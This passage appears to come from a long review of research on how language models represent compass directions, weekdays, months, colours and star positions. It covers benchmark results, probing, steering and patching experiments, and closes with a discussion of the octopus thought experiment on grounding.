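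A model might fail only because it missed the instruction, so the researchers also asked it an easier question, which was to state the changed directions. A model that states them correctly but misplaces the objects has understood the new layout but failed to apply it. GPT-4 usually passed these checks across the study's tasks.

All four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM 2) did worse on average when the axes changed. GPT-4 was the most accurate on the usual axes when told to think step by step, but its accuracy also fell the most. Rotation had barely lowered GPT-3's scores in the grid worlds, but those scores may have been no better than chance, which would have left them little room to fall.

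Swapping north and south usually hurt performance the least, and PaLM 2 did better with the swap than without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen this layout before, because some graphics software measures height downwards from the top. A simpler explanation is that the swap changes only two of the four directions, while a quarter-turn changes all of them. The fairest comparison is with swapping east and west, which is just as simple but probably less common in software.

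A model could solve the problem on the usual axes and then convert the answer, which adds a step where it can make a mistake. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility for a similar test with melodies, and conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the models had only memorised the usual layout.

### Lakes, islands and roads

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, kept the usual compass directions and tested whether models could apply them to a scene. They began with 100 simple questions, such as which way you are facing if you are watching the sun set. All eight models got more than 80% right, and there was only one question that every model got wrong. It describes a stadium with a north-facing entrance and a VIP section on the left. The expected answer is east, which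 is correct for someone walking in, but every model answered west, as it would be for someone looking out.

The harder set has 5,760 questions built from six templates. In one of them, you are walking south along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to say where the lake is. You are on its east shore, so the lake is to the west. The direction you are walking in makes no difference. The other templates work in much the same way:

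| Where you are | What the question asks for | Answer if you are on the east side |
|---|---|---|
| Lake shore | The lake | West |
| Lake shore, then you turn back | The lake | West |
| Side of a park | The bandstand in the centre | West |
| Side of a road | The road | West |
| Island shore | The sea | East |
| Island shore, then you turn back | The sea | East |

The questions use all eight compass directions, ten ways of travelling and six grammatical subjects. Random guessing would score 12.5%, and always naming the opposite of the side you are on would score 67%. The best model score in 2024 was lower than that, at 59.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

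*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) reports results for 28 models. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest accuracy, at 92%. It scored only 55% on the road questions, which make up a sixth of the total, so it must have averaged about 99% on the other five templates. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, for a total of 83%.

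The wording of the road template may have caused the errors. The template gives the direction in which the road runs and ends with "In which direction is the road?", which could be a question about the road's orientation. GPT-4.5 usually gave a direction along the road. Cohn and Blackwell accept that the wording is ambiguous but doubt that this explains all the errors. They also suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on their questions, because its pattern of scores is so extreme.

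The version of o1 tested dates from December 2024, and no one appears to have published results for the leading models of 2026. Since o1 already answered nearly all the questions from the five clear templates correctly, newer models would probably have little left to improve on except the road questions.

#### Errors that geometry would not predict

Rotating every direction in a question by 90° doesn't change the underlying problem, so a model that reasoned only from the geometry should answer both versions equally well. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" instead of "west" 212 times and never made the reverse error. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" instead of "south" 138 times but made the reverse error only ten times. Changing the mode of travel also affected accuracy, although it doesn't change where a lake is.

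For 11 of the models in the 2025 paper, the most common mistake was an answer 90° from the correct one. Cohn and Blackwell take this as a sign that the confusion was not systematic. But the direction of travel is always at right angles to the correct answer, so a model that repeated the direction of travel would make this mistake.

Most models also did worse on the diagonal directions, and o1 used more text to reason about them. Northeast may be harder because a model has to combine north and east, or because its English name has two parts. Cohn and Blackwell suggest testing languages such as Finnish, where northeast is *koillinen*, a word unrelated to those for north (*pohjoinen*) and east (*itä*). If diagonals were no harder in Finnish, the English names would be the likely cause. Gyftou, Blackwell and colleagues have since extended this work across languages in *A Cross-Linguistic Evaluation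 of Cardinal Direction Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

### Small models trained on the templates

A model can also get a perfect score without much understanding of directions. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues trained a one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on Cohn and Blackwell's questions in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (November 2026). Before this training, the model scored 4.4%, well below chance, and about 72% of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. After training on roughly 78% of the questions, it scored 100%.

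The researchers then left out particular kinds of question from the training data and tested the model on what was missing:

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, without turning back | The other five templates | 58.7% |
| Lake, park and island, without turning back | The other three templates | 61.0% |
| Everything except roads | Roads | 100% |
| Everything except one of the eight answers | Questions with that answer | 93.9% |
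| No northeast or southwest in the question | Questions with the missing directions | 33.3% |

The model trained only on lakes scored almost perfectly on parks and roads but zero on islands. For islands, it kept answering with the direction opposite the given side, which would put the sea in the middle of the island. It could work out opposites but failed to account for the sea being outside an island.

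Training on lakes, parks and islands lowered accuracy on roads to 14%. Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and has no map of space. The results on islands and roads support the first claim, but the evidence doesn't establish the second, because the researchers tested only the model's answers, not its activations.

One of their results suggests the opposite. When no training question had a particular direction as its answer, the model still gave that direction 94% of the time when it was the right answer. It had probably learned in its original training that this direction was the opposite of another. But all 44 of its mistakes were on sentences about parks, so it didn't apply this knowledge equally to every kind of sentence.

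The 33% for missing diagonals may be weaker evidence than it looks that the model couldn't extend what it had learned to new directions. In every question, you walk at right angles to the side you are on, so any question that mentions northwest or southeast also mentions northeast or southwest. If the researchers removed every question containing northwest or southeast, they removed all the diagonals. The model would then have had to work out all four diagonal directions from the other four, which is much harder than filling in two missing ones.

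Andreakis and colleagues eventually got the model to 100% with training sentences that used none of the benchmark's subjects or ways of travelling, but they had to add paraphrases of each template. Just before the last addition, the model scored 99.9%, and its five remaining errors were all about unicycling southeast along the southwest side of a road. The same method raised three other small models to 100% from scores between 13% and 22%.

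### Opposites as negative vectors

A model's hidden states can show whether it arranges directions geometrically, regardless of its answers. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an arrangement in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using "above", "below", "left", "right", "in front" and "behind" instead of compass words.

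They expected opposites to be negatives of each other (right = −left), independent relations to be perpendicular (the inner product of left and above is zero), and relations to combine by addition (the vector for "above and left" is roughly above + left). Compass directions on perpendicular axes have the same three properties.

The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and took the hidden state at the last word. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. Each relation has its own probe vector, so the researchers could compare the vectors for opposite relations. In the table, 0° means that two relations are exact opposites and 90° means that they are unrelated.

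| Pair, at layer 24 | Full hidden state | Reduced to three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

After PCA reduces the hidden state to three dimensions, all three pairs are close to being opposites, but in the full hidden state only left and right are. If "in front" and "behind" each combine a part that points in opposite directions with a part unrelated to space, PCA can discard the unrelated part and leave a pair of opposites. The three-dimensional space may still matter to the model, since later layers could read only from it, but the directions are arranged much more neatly there than in the full hidden state.

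Adding vectors gives a similar result. The sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" was within about 7° of the vector for "diagonally above and to the right" in the reduced space, but 67° away in the full space. Some of the agreement could come from the phrase repeating both words, the same problem as with "northeast".

#### Adding a direction to the hidden state

Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the model used these vectors. They added the vector for a relation to the hidden state at the final token and asked the model where the object was. If the model used the vectors, adding "left" should make it answer "left" whatever the sentence said. The model answered with the added relation in all 100 trials for each of above, below and left, in 79 for right and 62 for in front, but in only 5 for behind. Overall, it did so in 74% of trials.

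The vectors therefore affect the model's output, except for "behind". But adding the "left" vector might only make the word "left" more likely, without changing where the model represents the cup. A more convincing test would be to add the "above" vector to a sentence about a cup and a table, then ask where the table is. If the model answered "below", it would be using the relation between the two directions.

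### Spatial information in the middle layers

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' hidden states with their performance on three kinds of spatial task. In the first, models had to combine relations such as "A is left of B" and "B is above C". In the second, the closest to reasoning about a compass, they had to work out an orientation after a series of turns or changes of viewpoint. In the third, they had to follow a list of movements and give the final position. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

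In English, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 49% on relations, 28% on orientation and 62% on movements. Linear probes explained at most 37% of the variation in relative position and 40% of the variation in final position, although the paper's text gives about 25% for final position. They explained almost none of the variation in orientation, the task on which the model scored lowest.

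Llama 3 8B broke this pattern. Probes recovered about as much from its hidden states as from Qwen's, but it scored only 4%, 2% and 2%. These scores are so low that the model was probably failing to answer in the required format. Even so, they illustrate how little a probe's success can reveal about a model's answers.

An and colleagues report that spatial information peaks in the middle layers and fades before the final layer. In the tuned Qwen model, the best layers were 19 and 20 out of 28. The paper gives the untuned version's best layer as 31, which doesn't exist, so that result is harder to trust. By altering the hidden states, they found that spatial information could influence answers, but they describe it as only weakly integrated into the final predictions.

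As with colour, the fading alone doesn't show that the information goes unused, because the last layers mainly have to encode the next token.

### Star positions

The directions of the stars as seen from Earth form a sphere, much as compass directions form a ring. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere in seven models with between 32 billion and 235 billion weights.

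They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 others such as the Pleiades. Each appeared in 25 prompts like "the closest constellation to X is", which are about nearness and don't mention coordinates. The researchers reduced the hidden states at the last token to their first eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to positions on the sphere. Each time, they left out one object, fitted the map to the rest and predicted the missing object's position.

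At the best layers of six of the models, the median error was about 12° to 21°, and the map explained 65% to 85% of the variation. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°. The typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the model's sphere usually puts an object in the right part of the sky but not always in the right constellation. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked whether the stars might lie on a flat chart instead, which would have to cut the sky somewhere and separate the stars on either side of the cut. They found no sign of such a cut.

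The sphere depended heavily on the prompts, and it almost disappeared from the first eight components when they asked about an object's age or brightness instead. After "the closest constellation to X is", the next word should be the name of one of X's neighbours. Two stars near each other often have the same neighbours, so their hidden states could be similar because the prompts lead to similar answers. The sphere may therefore be a by-product of many separate facts about which objects are close together.

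*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends Karkada and colleagues' theory from cycles to other symmetrical shapes. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the strongest patterns in the word vectors are spherical harmonics, the spherical equivalent of waves around a circle. The first three produce an ordinary sphere. The next five bend it into further dimensions, as the second wave does to the circle of months. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in five of the seven models.

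They also built word vectors from four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in total. The median cosine between an object's predicted and true directions was 0.68, an error of about 47°. These predictions are much rougher than the large models' sphere, but the four books were enough to partly recover where objects are in the sky.

The models' answers contain far more information about the sky than the sphere does. When asked directly for coordinates, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, yet it was the only model in which the researchers found hardly any sphere. Its accurate answers must therefore have another source, perhaps memorised coordinates for each object.

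### No published ring of compass words

Researchers have found many circles in language models' activations, but none of the published ones seems to be for the eight compass words. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) directly measures a circle for weekdays in Mistral 7B. The model had to add a number of days to a starting day. The researchers subtracted the parts of its layer-25 hidden states that they could predict from the starting day alone or the number alone. The remainder formed a clear circle of answers, which a plain PCA plot had not revealed.

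No one appears to have done the same for north, northeast and the rest, so there is less evidence on the geometry of directions than on that of colour. Tehenan and colleagues studied other direction words, and the star study concerns names of objects, so neither result shows whether "north" lies between "northwest" and "northeast".

The embeddings of compass directions may not mirror the compass, because phrases such as "north and south" could bring opposites closer together than neighbours, as in the earlier eigenvalue example. English spellings would also make a plot hard to interpret, since a name like "northeast" contains the names of its neighbours and could produce the ring by itself. Finnish would be a better choice because its names for the diagonals aren't built this way.

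### When a model has the circle but doesn't compute with it

Even a perfect ring of compass words might not help a model to reason. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It represents months as a circle when it reads August and again when it produces February, but it doesn't get from one to the other by moving halfway round the circle. It uses the same addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

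Similarly, a model that represents the compass words in a neat ring might still answer from memorised pairs of opposites. Those pairs would be enough to answer the lake questions, which never require more than an opposite, but not a question about turning 135°.

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved hidden states gradually around the circle of weekdays. The model's behaviour changed in steps, as though there were seven separate states with nothing between them. They found no inputs that filled the gaps, even when they tried times of day and cases where the day was uncertain. The compass would be a good place to repeat this test because real directions lie between its eight points. North-northeast, for example, should fall halfway between north and northeast.

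*Context Is King* (2026) describes prompts that arrange a set of concepts in a ring. Across eight models, those whose hidden states matched the ring more closely were also better at identifying neighbouring items, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But larger models tended to do better on both measures, so the ring may not be the reason for their better answers. Comparing prompts within a single model would remove the effect of size. If the model made more mistakes on prompts where its ring was less regular, that would be stronger evidence that it was using the ring.

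## Whether changing the geometry changes the answer

A linear probe can find a property in a hidden state even if the model never uses it. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, a city's population and its latitude, and every later layer multiplies the latitude by zero. A probe would recover the latitude perfectly, yet erasing it would not affect the model's output. *Line of Sight* (2025) warns that probes often find features that play no causal role in the model.

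In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied vectors from language models that influence which sentence structure a model prefers. The vectors contained information about how strongly a verb favours one structure over another, and editing that information shifted the models' preferences. The vectors also contained an error signal that could have explained how the models adapt to examples in their prompts, but the models didn't use it when producing sentences.

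To find out whether a model uses the geometry of its hidden states, researchers have to change a hidden state while the model is running, without changing the prompt or the weights, and see whether the answer changes. They can move the hidden state in a chosen direction, which is called steering, or copy part of a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, which is called patching. Such experiments can test for the causal sensitivity that Shea requires.

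An intervention is most informative when researchers predict which new answer it should produce. A large enough change to a hidden state will disrupt almost any answer, so a changed answer alone isn't enough to show that the model uses the geometry.

### Pushing cities across the map

Two studies from 2023 began to separate probing from intervention for maps of the world, using models that are now far out of date.

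Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the last token of each name. About 60% of the way through the layers, the probes explained 88% of the variation among held-out places in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. Small neural networks used as probes did only slightly better. Gurnee and Tegmark say these results don't imply the models use the coordinates.

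They also worried that the map might come from the probe. If a model records only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, a linear probe can assign each direction the latitude and longitude of that country's centre. The probe's predictions would then form a rough world map, even though the model had not recorded where the countries are.

Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probe tended to get a missing country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. They call this weak evidence that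 the model has coordinates of its own, because it might instead have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

In one intervention, they took a neuron in the smallest model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixed it at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written. The predicted decade changed for all three works they show. The neuron therefore affects the dates the model predicts, but this doesn't establish whether the model uses a city's coordinates.

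Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested that directly in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and changed the hidden state at the last token of the name at layer 12. They had a probe trained to predict coordinates from such states, and used its gradient to find the small change to the hidden state that would most quickly reduce the error in the predicted position. They took 80 steps in that direction, to move the predicted position towards the city's true one, or 80 steps in the opposite direction.

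| Change in | Pushed towards the true position | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Top-5 accuracy | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Raw score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that better spatial information hardly helped GPT-Neo because the model was already close to the best it could do, while removing the information severely hurt its performance. They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to predict the country.

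The explanation is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Pushing away reduced both kinds of accuracy almost to zero, so they must have started at about 0.50 and 0.70. GPT-Neo was therefore getting about half of the countries wrong, and if it worked out the country from the city's position, correcting the position should have fixed more than about two answers in a thousand. Some of its mistakes may have had other causes, such as continuing with a word that isn't a country, but probably not all of them did.

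A simpler explanation for the difference is that the two pushes were not equally large. With a linear probe and a squared-error loss, if a step towards the target shrinks the error by 5%, the corresponding step away enlarges it by 5%. After 80 steps, the error has fallen to about 2% of its original size in one direction and grown to about 50 times that size in the other. The push away has also moved the hidden state about 50 times as far as the push towards the target. These numbers are invented, and they would differ for the nonlinear probes and the loss based on distance over the Earth's surface that Chen and colleagues also used. Even so, a push away from a target may have no natural stopping point, as a push towards it does.

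The obvious control is a random push of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which moves hidden states between languages, rescales its random vectors to the length of the intended change. Chen and colleagues found that random noise had no effect in a related test, but they report no random push for the country prompts. Without one, the fall of 0.4959 could mean that the model uses coordinates, or just that it can't process a badly distorted hidden state.

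Their most informative result came from the related test, in which they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's final hidden states. When they pushed the hidden state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell. General damage wouldn't produce this pattern. However, the shift was too small to change the predicted country, and the test didn't show whether the model's own answers would change. The push may also have changed features for countries or continents instead of coordinates, the same concern Gurnee and Tegmark raised.

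### Moving around the circle of weekdays

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along a curve through states that the model normally produces, to avoid pushing them into unfamiliar regions. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

#### Fitting the two curves

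The researchers used 49 weekday questions, one for each combination of seven starting days and seven intervals. For each question, they took the last token's hidden state at layer 28 of the model's 32 layers. They reduced these states with PCA, averaged the ones that shared a correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They ordered the days along the curve by their angles in the first two principal components, and this order matched the calendar.

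The second curve describes the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. When the right answer is Monday, Llama gives Monday most of the probability, and Sunday and Tuesday most of the rest. The average answers for the seven days therefore also form a ring. To measure distances between them, the researchers took the square root of every probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of these roots do too, which puts every answer on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance between two answers p and q is then

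d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between hidden states matched the second curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. Modell and colleagues drew the same distinction for hue, between length along a loop and distance across it. So far, this evidence is only correlational.

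#### Steering along the curve or across it

The researchers then replaced Llama's hidden state with a series of 50 points leading from one day's average to another's. Along the curve from Monday to Friday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more probable near the middle of the line than any expected answer.

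A flat circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days shows why. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no hidden state normally lies and where the distances to all seven days are similar. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast for hidden states that vary with the mean of a distribution. Steering in a straight line took the model's predictions far outside the intended range of distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer to that range.

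To put a number on naturalness, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each answer p along a path with the nearest answer q on the second curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance,

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

It is zero if the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. For example, suppose p is split evenly between Monday and Thursday, while q gives Monday 80% and Sunday and Tuesday 10% each. Only Monday contributes to the sum, which is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, so the distance is 0.46. The total over a path was:

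| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line is consistently worse, by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but the absolute difference for weekdays is small. According to the paper's appendix, the totals are sums over the 50 points, so an average point on the straight line has a distance of about 0.019. This corresponds to an overlap of 0.98 with a natural answer, compared with 0.99 on the curve, so the strange answers must be confined to a short stretch of the path.

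Part of the result also follows from how the researchers built the curve. The curve passes through each day's average hidden state, so following it from Monday to Thursday inserts the average for Tuesday and then Wednesday. Llama would probably name those days in turn even if the seven averages were at right angles to one another and formed no circle. A path made of straight segments from each day to the next would be a good comparison. If Llama's answers along that path were just as natural, the smooth curve between the days would add nothing.

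It is also unclear what a natural answer halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would be. No question in the set has such an answer, so the second curve is interpolated there. The stepwise changes that Gupta and colleagues found suggest that the stretches of the curve between days may not represent anything.

#### Starting from the answers

The reverse test is more convincing because it doesn't start from the curve of hidden states. The researchers chose a path along the curve of answers, such as one from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 points on it. They then searched by computer for a path of hidden states that would make Llama give those answers. If the model's output were unrelated to the shape of the loop, many differently shaped paths could produce the answers equally well.

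The paths that the search found resembled the original curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. Letters gave a similar result, but the paths for ages scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

These scores are somewhat inflated because the search could use only the first 32 principal components of the space in which the researchers fitted the curve, and the comparison ignored movement in directions the curve doesn't use. Even so, nothing forced the search to go round the loop.

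Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the same team, points out that the shapes of hidden states and answers did not have to match. The match also appeared in a layout that the model can't have learned from ordinary text. Wurgaft and colleagues placed unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences in which each noun was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. The hidden states formed a curved sheet. Steering along one of its dimensions moved the model's predictions up or down the grid while hardly affecting their horizontal position.

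### Months that the model adds as numbers

Llama also represents the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* found, mainly through patching, that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6.

The researchers first located the calculation. They searched the hidden state at the last token for a small set of directions that carried the starting month. If the directions were right, copying that part of the state from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October. This worked more than 95% of the time just before the main block of neurons in layer 18. Immediately after that block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could copy the answer instead. The block must therefore combine the month and the interval.

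#### Patching between sums and months

If Llama adds numbers at this point, the hidden state for "6 + 8 =" should be interchangeable with the one for "six months after August". The researchers copied the relevant part of the first into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from months into sums, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting 114 as well as 14.

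The clearest evidence against the month circle comes from sums that differ by 12. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point because both mean March. In the patching experiment, these sums led to different numbers, so the hidden state at layer 18 still distinguished them. Even when Llama answered wrongly, patching often revealed the correct sum. For instance, it could compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert 30 to June.

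The calculation does use circles, but they represent numbers. One has a period of 10, so 4 and 14 share a position, and others have periods such as 2 and 5. The number 14 is at 0 on the circle of period 2 and at 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. Llama adds on each circle separately, and the positions together identify the sum. The researchers traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the block. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero left it at 86%.

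The months form a circle at the last token only at layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition. Someone who plotted the hidden states there could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model did the addition by moving around the circle.

In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's researchers had to enlarge the number circles to ten times their normal size before steering on them changed the answer, which they acknowledge leaves a gap in their explanation. They didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, or test questions about how far apart two months are, for which a month circle might be more useful.

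#### Training the circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether making Llama's number circles more regular would improve its answers. On 1,074 month questions with intervals of up to 95 months, the model initially scored 36.3%. They trained a small set of extra weights to bring the hidden states at layer 18 closer to perfect circles, using no information about whether the model's answers were right. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the correct answers.

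When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved circles back into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain from training by instead copying the 16 directions that training had changed most. Training towards a better geometry therefore improved the model mainly through changes outside the circles, so the gain is not strong evidence that the shape of the circles controls the answers. The original circles may already have been good enough for addition, with most of the errors arising later, when the model converts large sums to months. That would fit the earlier finding about "twenty months after October".

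### Reading an answer from a loop

The weekday and month studies used the same model and don't contradict each other. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, well after the addition at layer 18, and say they chose a late layer so the geometry would be fully formed. Their results support the claim that Llama's last few layers convert a position on the loop into a word, and that nearby positions produce similar answers, but don't show that the model gets from Monday to Friday by moving around the loop.

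*Arithmetic in the Wild* supports the claim that Llama calculates by combining a month and an interval as numbers. Later layers may still read the answer from the month circle, so the study doesn't show that the circle is useless. It also doesn't show that other models work the same way, or that Llama answers other kinds of question this way.

A correspondence is exploited only if the structure also helps to explain the model's success. The number circles plausibly meet this condition, because adding positions on them corresponds to adding numbers, and accuracy collapses without the neurons that do this addition. The case for the loop of weekdays is weaker. Its shape explains why Llama gives some probability to Sunday and Tuesday when the answer is Monday, but that is a small mistake. Seven unrelated points, each linked to its own word, would be enough to produce the right answers.

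### Interventions on colour and direction

Bhalla and colleagues came closest to intervening on a hue circle in a language model, in an experiment with colour codes in Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the hidden states at layer 19 into five to ten groups by hue and averaged each group. They then moved one prompt's hidden state in small steps from each average to the next and recorded the probabilities of seven words, from "red" to "purple". They report that the probabilities changed smoothly and predictably.

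However, like the weekday curve, the path goes through the average for each hue, so the words would probably appear in order whatever the shape of the surface. The inputs were also hex codes, not colour words, and naming a colour doesn't require using any relation between hues. A more informative test would be to move the hidden state for "green" towards "blue" and ask the model whether the colour is closer to yellow or to purple.

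Other experiments changed colour representations in models that process images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* found that removing the vector for an object's true colour and adding the vector for another could make the models report the new colour. The researchers made 300 such swaps on 60 photographs, covering every ordered pair of six colours. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) had less success with images of coloured text. Editing only the ink colour worked in 37% to 41% of cases, depending on the wording, and the vectors for the written words were about twice as long as those for the colours. Both experiments swapped one colour for another, so neither tested whether intermediate hues or the order of the hues matter.

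No one appears to have published an intervention on a ring of compass words. Tehenan and colleagues came closest by steering with words such as "left" and "above", but they used separate vectors instead of moving a state around a ring.

#### An experiment on the compass

Such an experiment could use questions like "You are facing east and turn right by 135°. Which way are you facing now?" Answering them takes more than a list of opposites. The model would have to answer reliably without writing out its reasoning, because writing it out could let the model recover from the intervention by rereading the question. Asking in Finnish would again avoid the overlap between English direction names.

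Researchers would first average the hidden states for each direction over many sentences and look for a plane in which the eight averages form a ring. If they found one, they could turn a hidden state h within that plane and leave everything else unchanged. Let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1 pointing towards east and north in the plane, and let x and y be the state's coordinates along them, measured from the ring's centre. A clockwise turn by an angle α gives

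x′ = x cos α + y sin α, y′ = y cos α − x sin α,

and the new hidden state is h + (x′ − x)u + (y′ − y)v.

Turning "east" by 45° should make the model answer as though the question contained "southeast", so its answer should change from southwest to west. That result would show that the model uses the plane, but not that it computes with the ring, because a model that had memorised the answers for all eight directions would respond identically. A turn of 22.5° would be a better test. If the model computes an angle, the probability should be split about equally between southwest and west, or go to west-southwest. If it looks up the nearest direction, it should keep answering southwest until the state is close to "southeast", then switch abruptly to west. Zhou and colleagues' method of editing a graded property towards chosen values could be adapted for this test, with the cosine and sine of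 the compass angle as the two properties.

Rotating the same state in a random plane, by an angle that moves it the same distance, would show how much of the effect was just disruption. Repeating the intervention at every layer would help separate the calculation from the final choice of word.

The month study suggests that the model may instead convert directions to bearings in degrees and add them. East is 90°, so the question above becomes 90 + 135 = 225, which is southwest. To check, researchers could copy the hidden state for "90 + 135 =" into a compass question and see whether the model answers "southwest". They could also copy the hidden state the other way, from a question about facing northwest and turning right by 90° into an ordinary sum. An answer of 405 would mean that the model had added 315 and 90 as plain numbers. A model that computed on a compass ring could not produce 405,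 because 405° and 45° are the same point on the ring.

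## Whether the geometry represents the world or only patterns of word use

Even an experiment showing that a model computes on a hue circle would not settle whether the circle represents colours or only patterns in the use of colour words. Suppose a model places "red" nearer to "green" than to "orange" because people writing about Christmas often mention red and green together. This placement is wrong as a map of how colours look, but accurate as a record of which words occur together. It is a mistake only if something makes the look of colours, rather than the use of their names, the standard for judging the model's embeddings.

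### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to occur together, and eventually it can predict how either person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. When that person writes about coconuts, the octopus may send back a sensible reply, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal with one.

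Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so good replies can't settle the matter. Bender and Koller were writing about understanding, but Williams notes that their example raises the same difficulty for internal representations. The octopus might arrange its colour signals in a loop and its direction signals in a ring, even though nothing had ever linked those signals to colours or directions.

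A second version of the thought experiment gives the system a large collection of photographs as well as text, but no information about which text goes with which photograph. The system then has to answer questions about a picture, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

### Finding the link by matching shapes

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard replied that matching structure can supply this link. Words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" appear together because mountains, trails and camping go together in people's experience. If the arrangement of words resembles the arrangement of things closely enough, aligning the two should show which word belongs to which thing. Kawakita and colleagues did something similar when they matched colours without using their labels.

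Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, looked for such a match between fourteen language models and fourteen image models. For each of about 6,000 kinds of object, they averaged an image model's embeddings of many photographs. They also averaged a language model's hidden states for the object's name over many Wikipedia sentences. With A for the image embeddings and B for the word embeddings, they used 70% of the objects to find the matrix R that minimises

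‖RA − B‖, where RᵀR = I.

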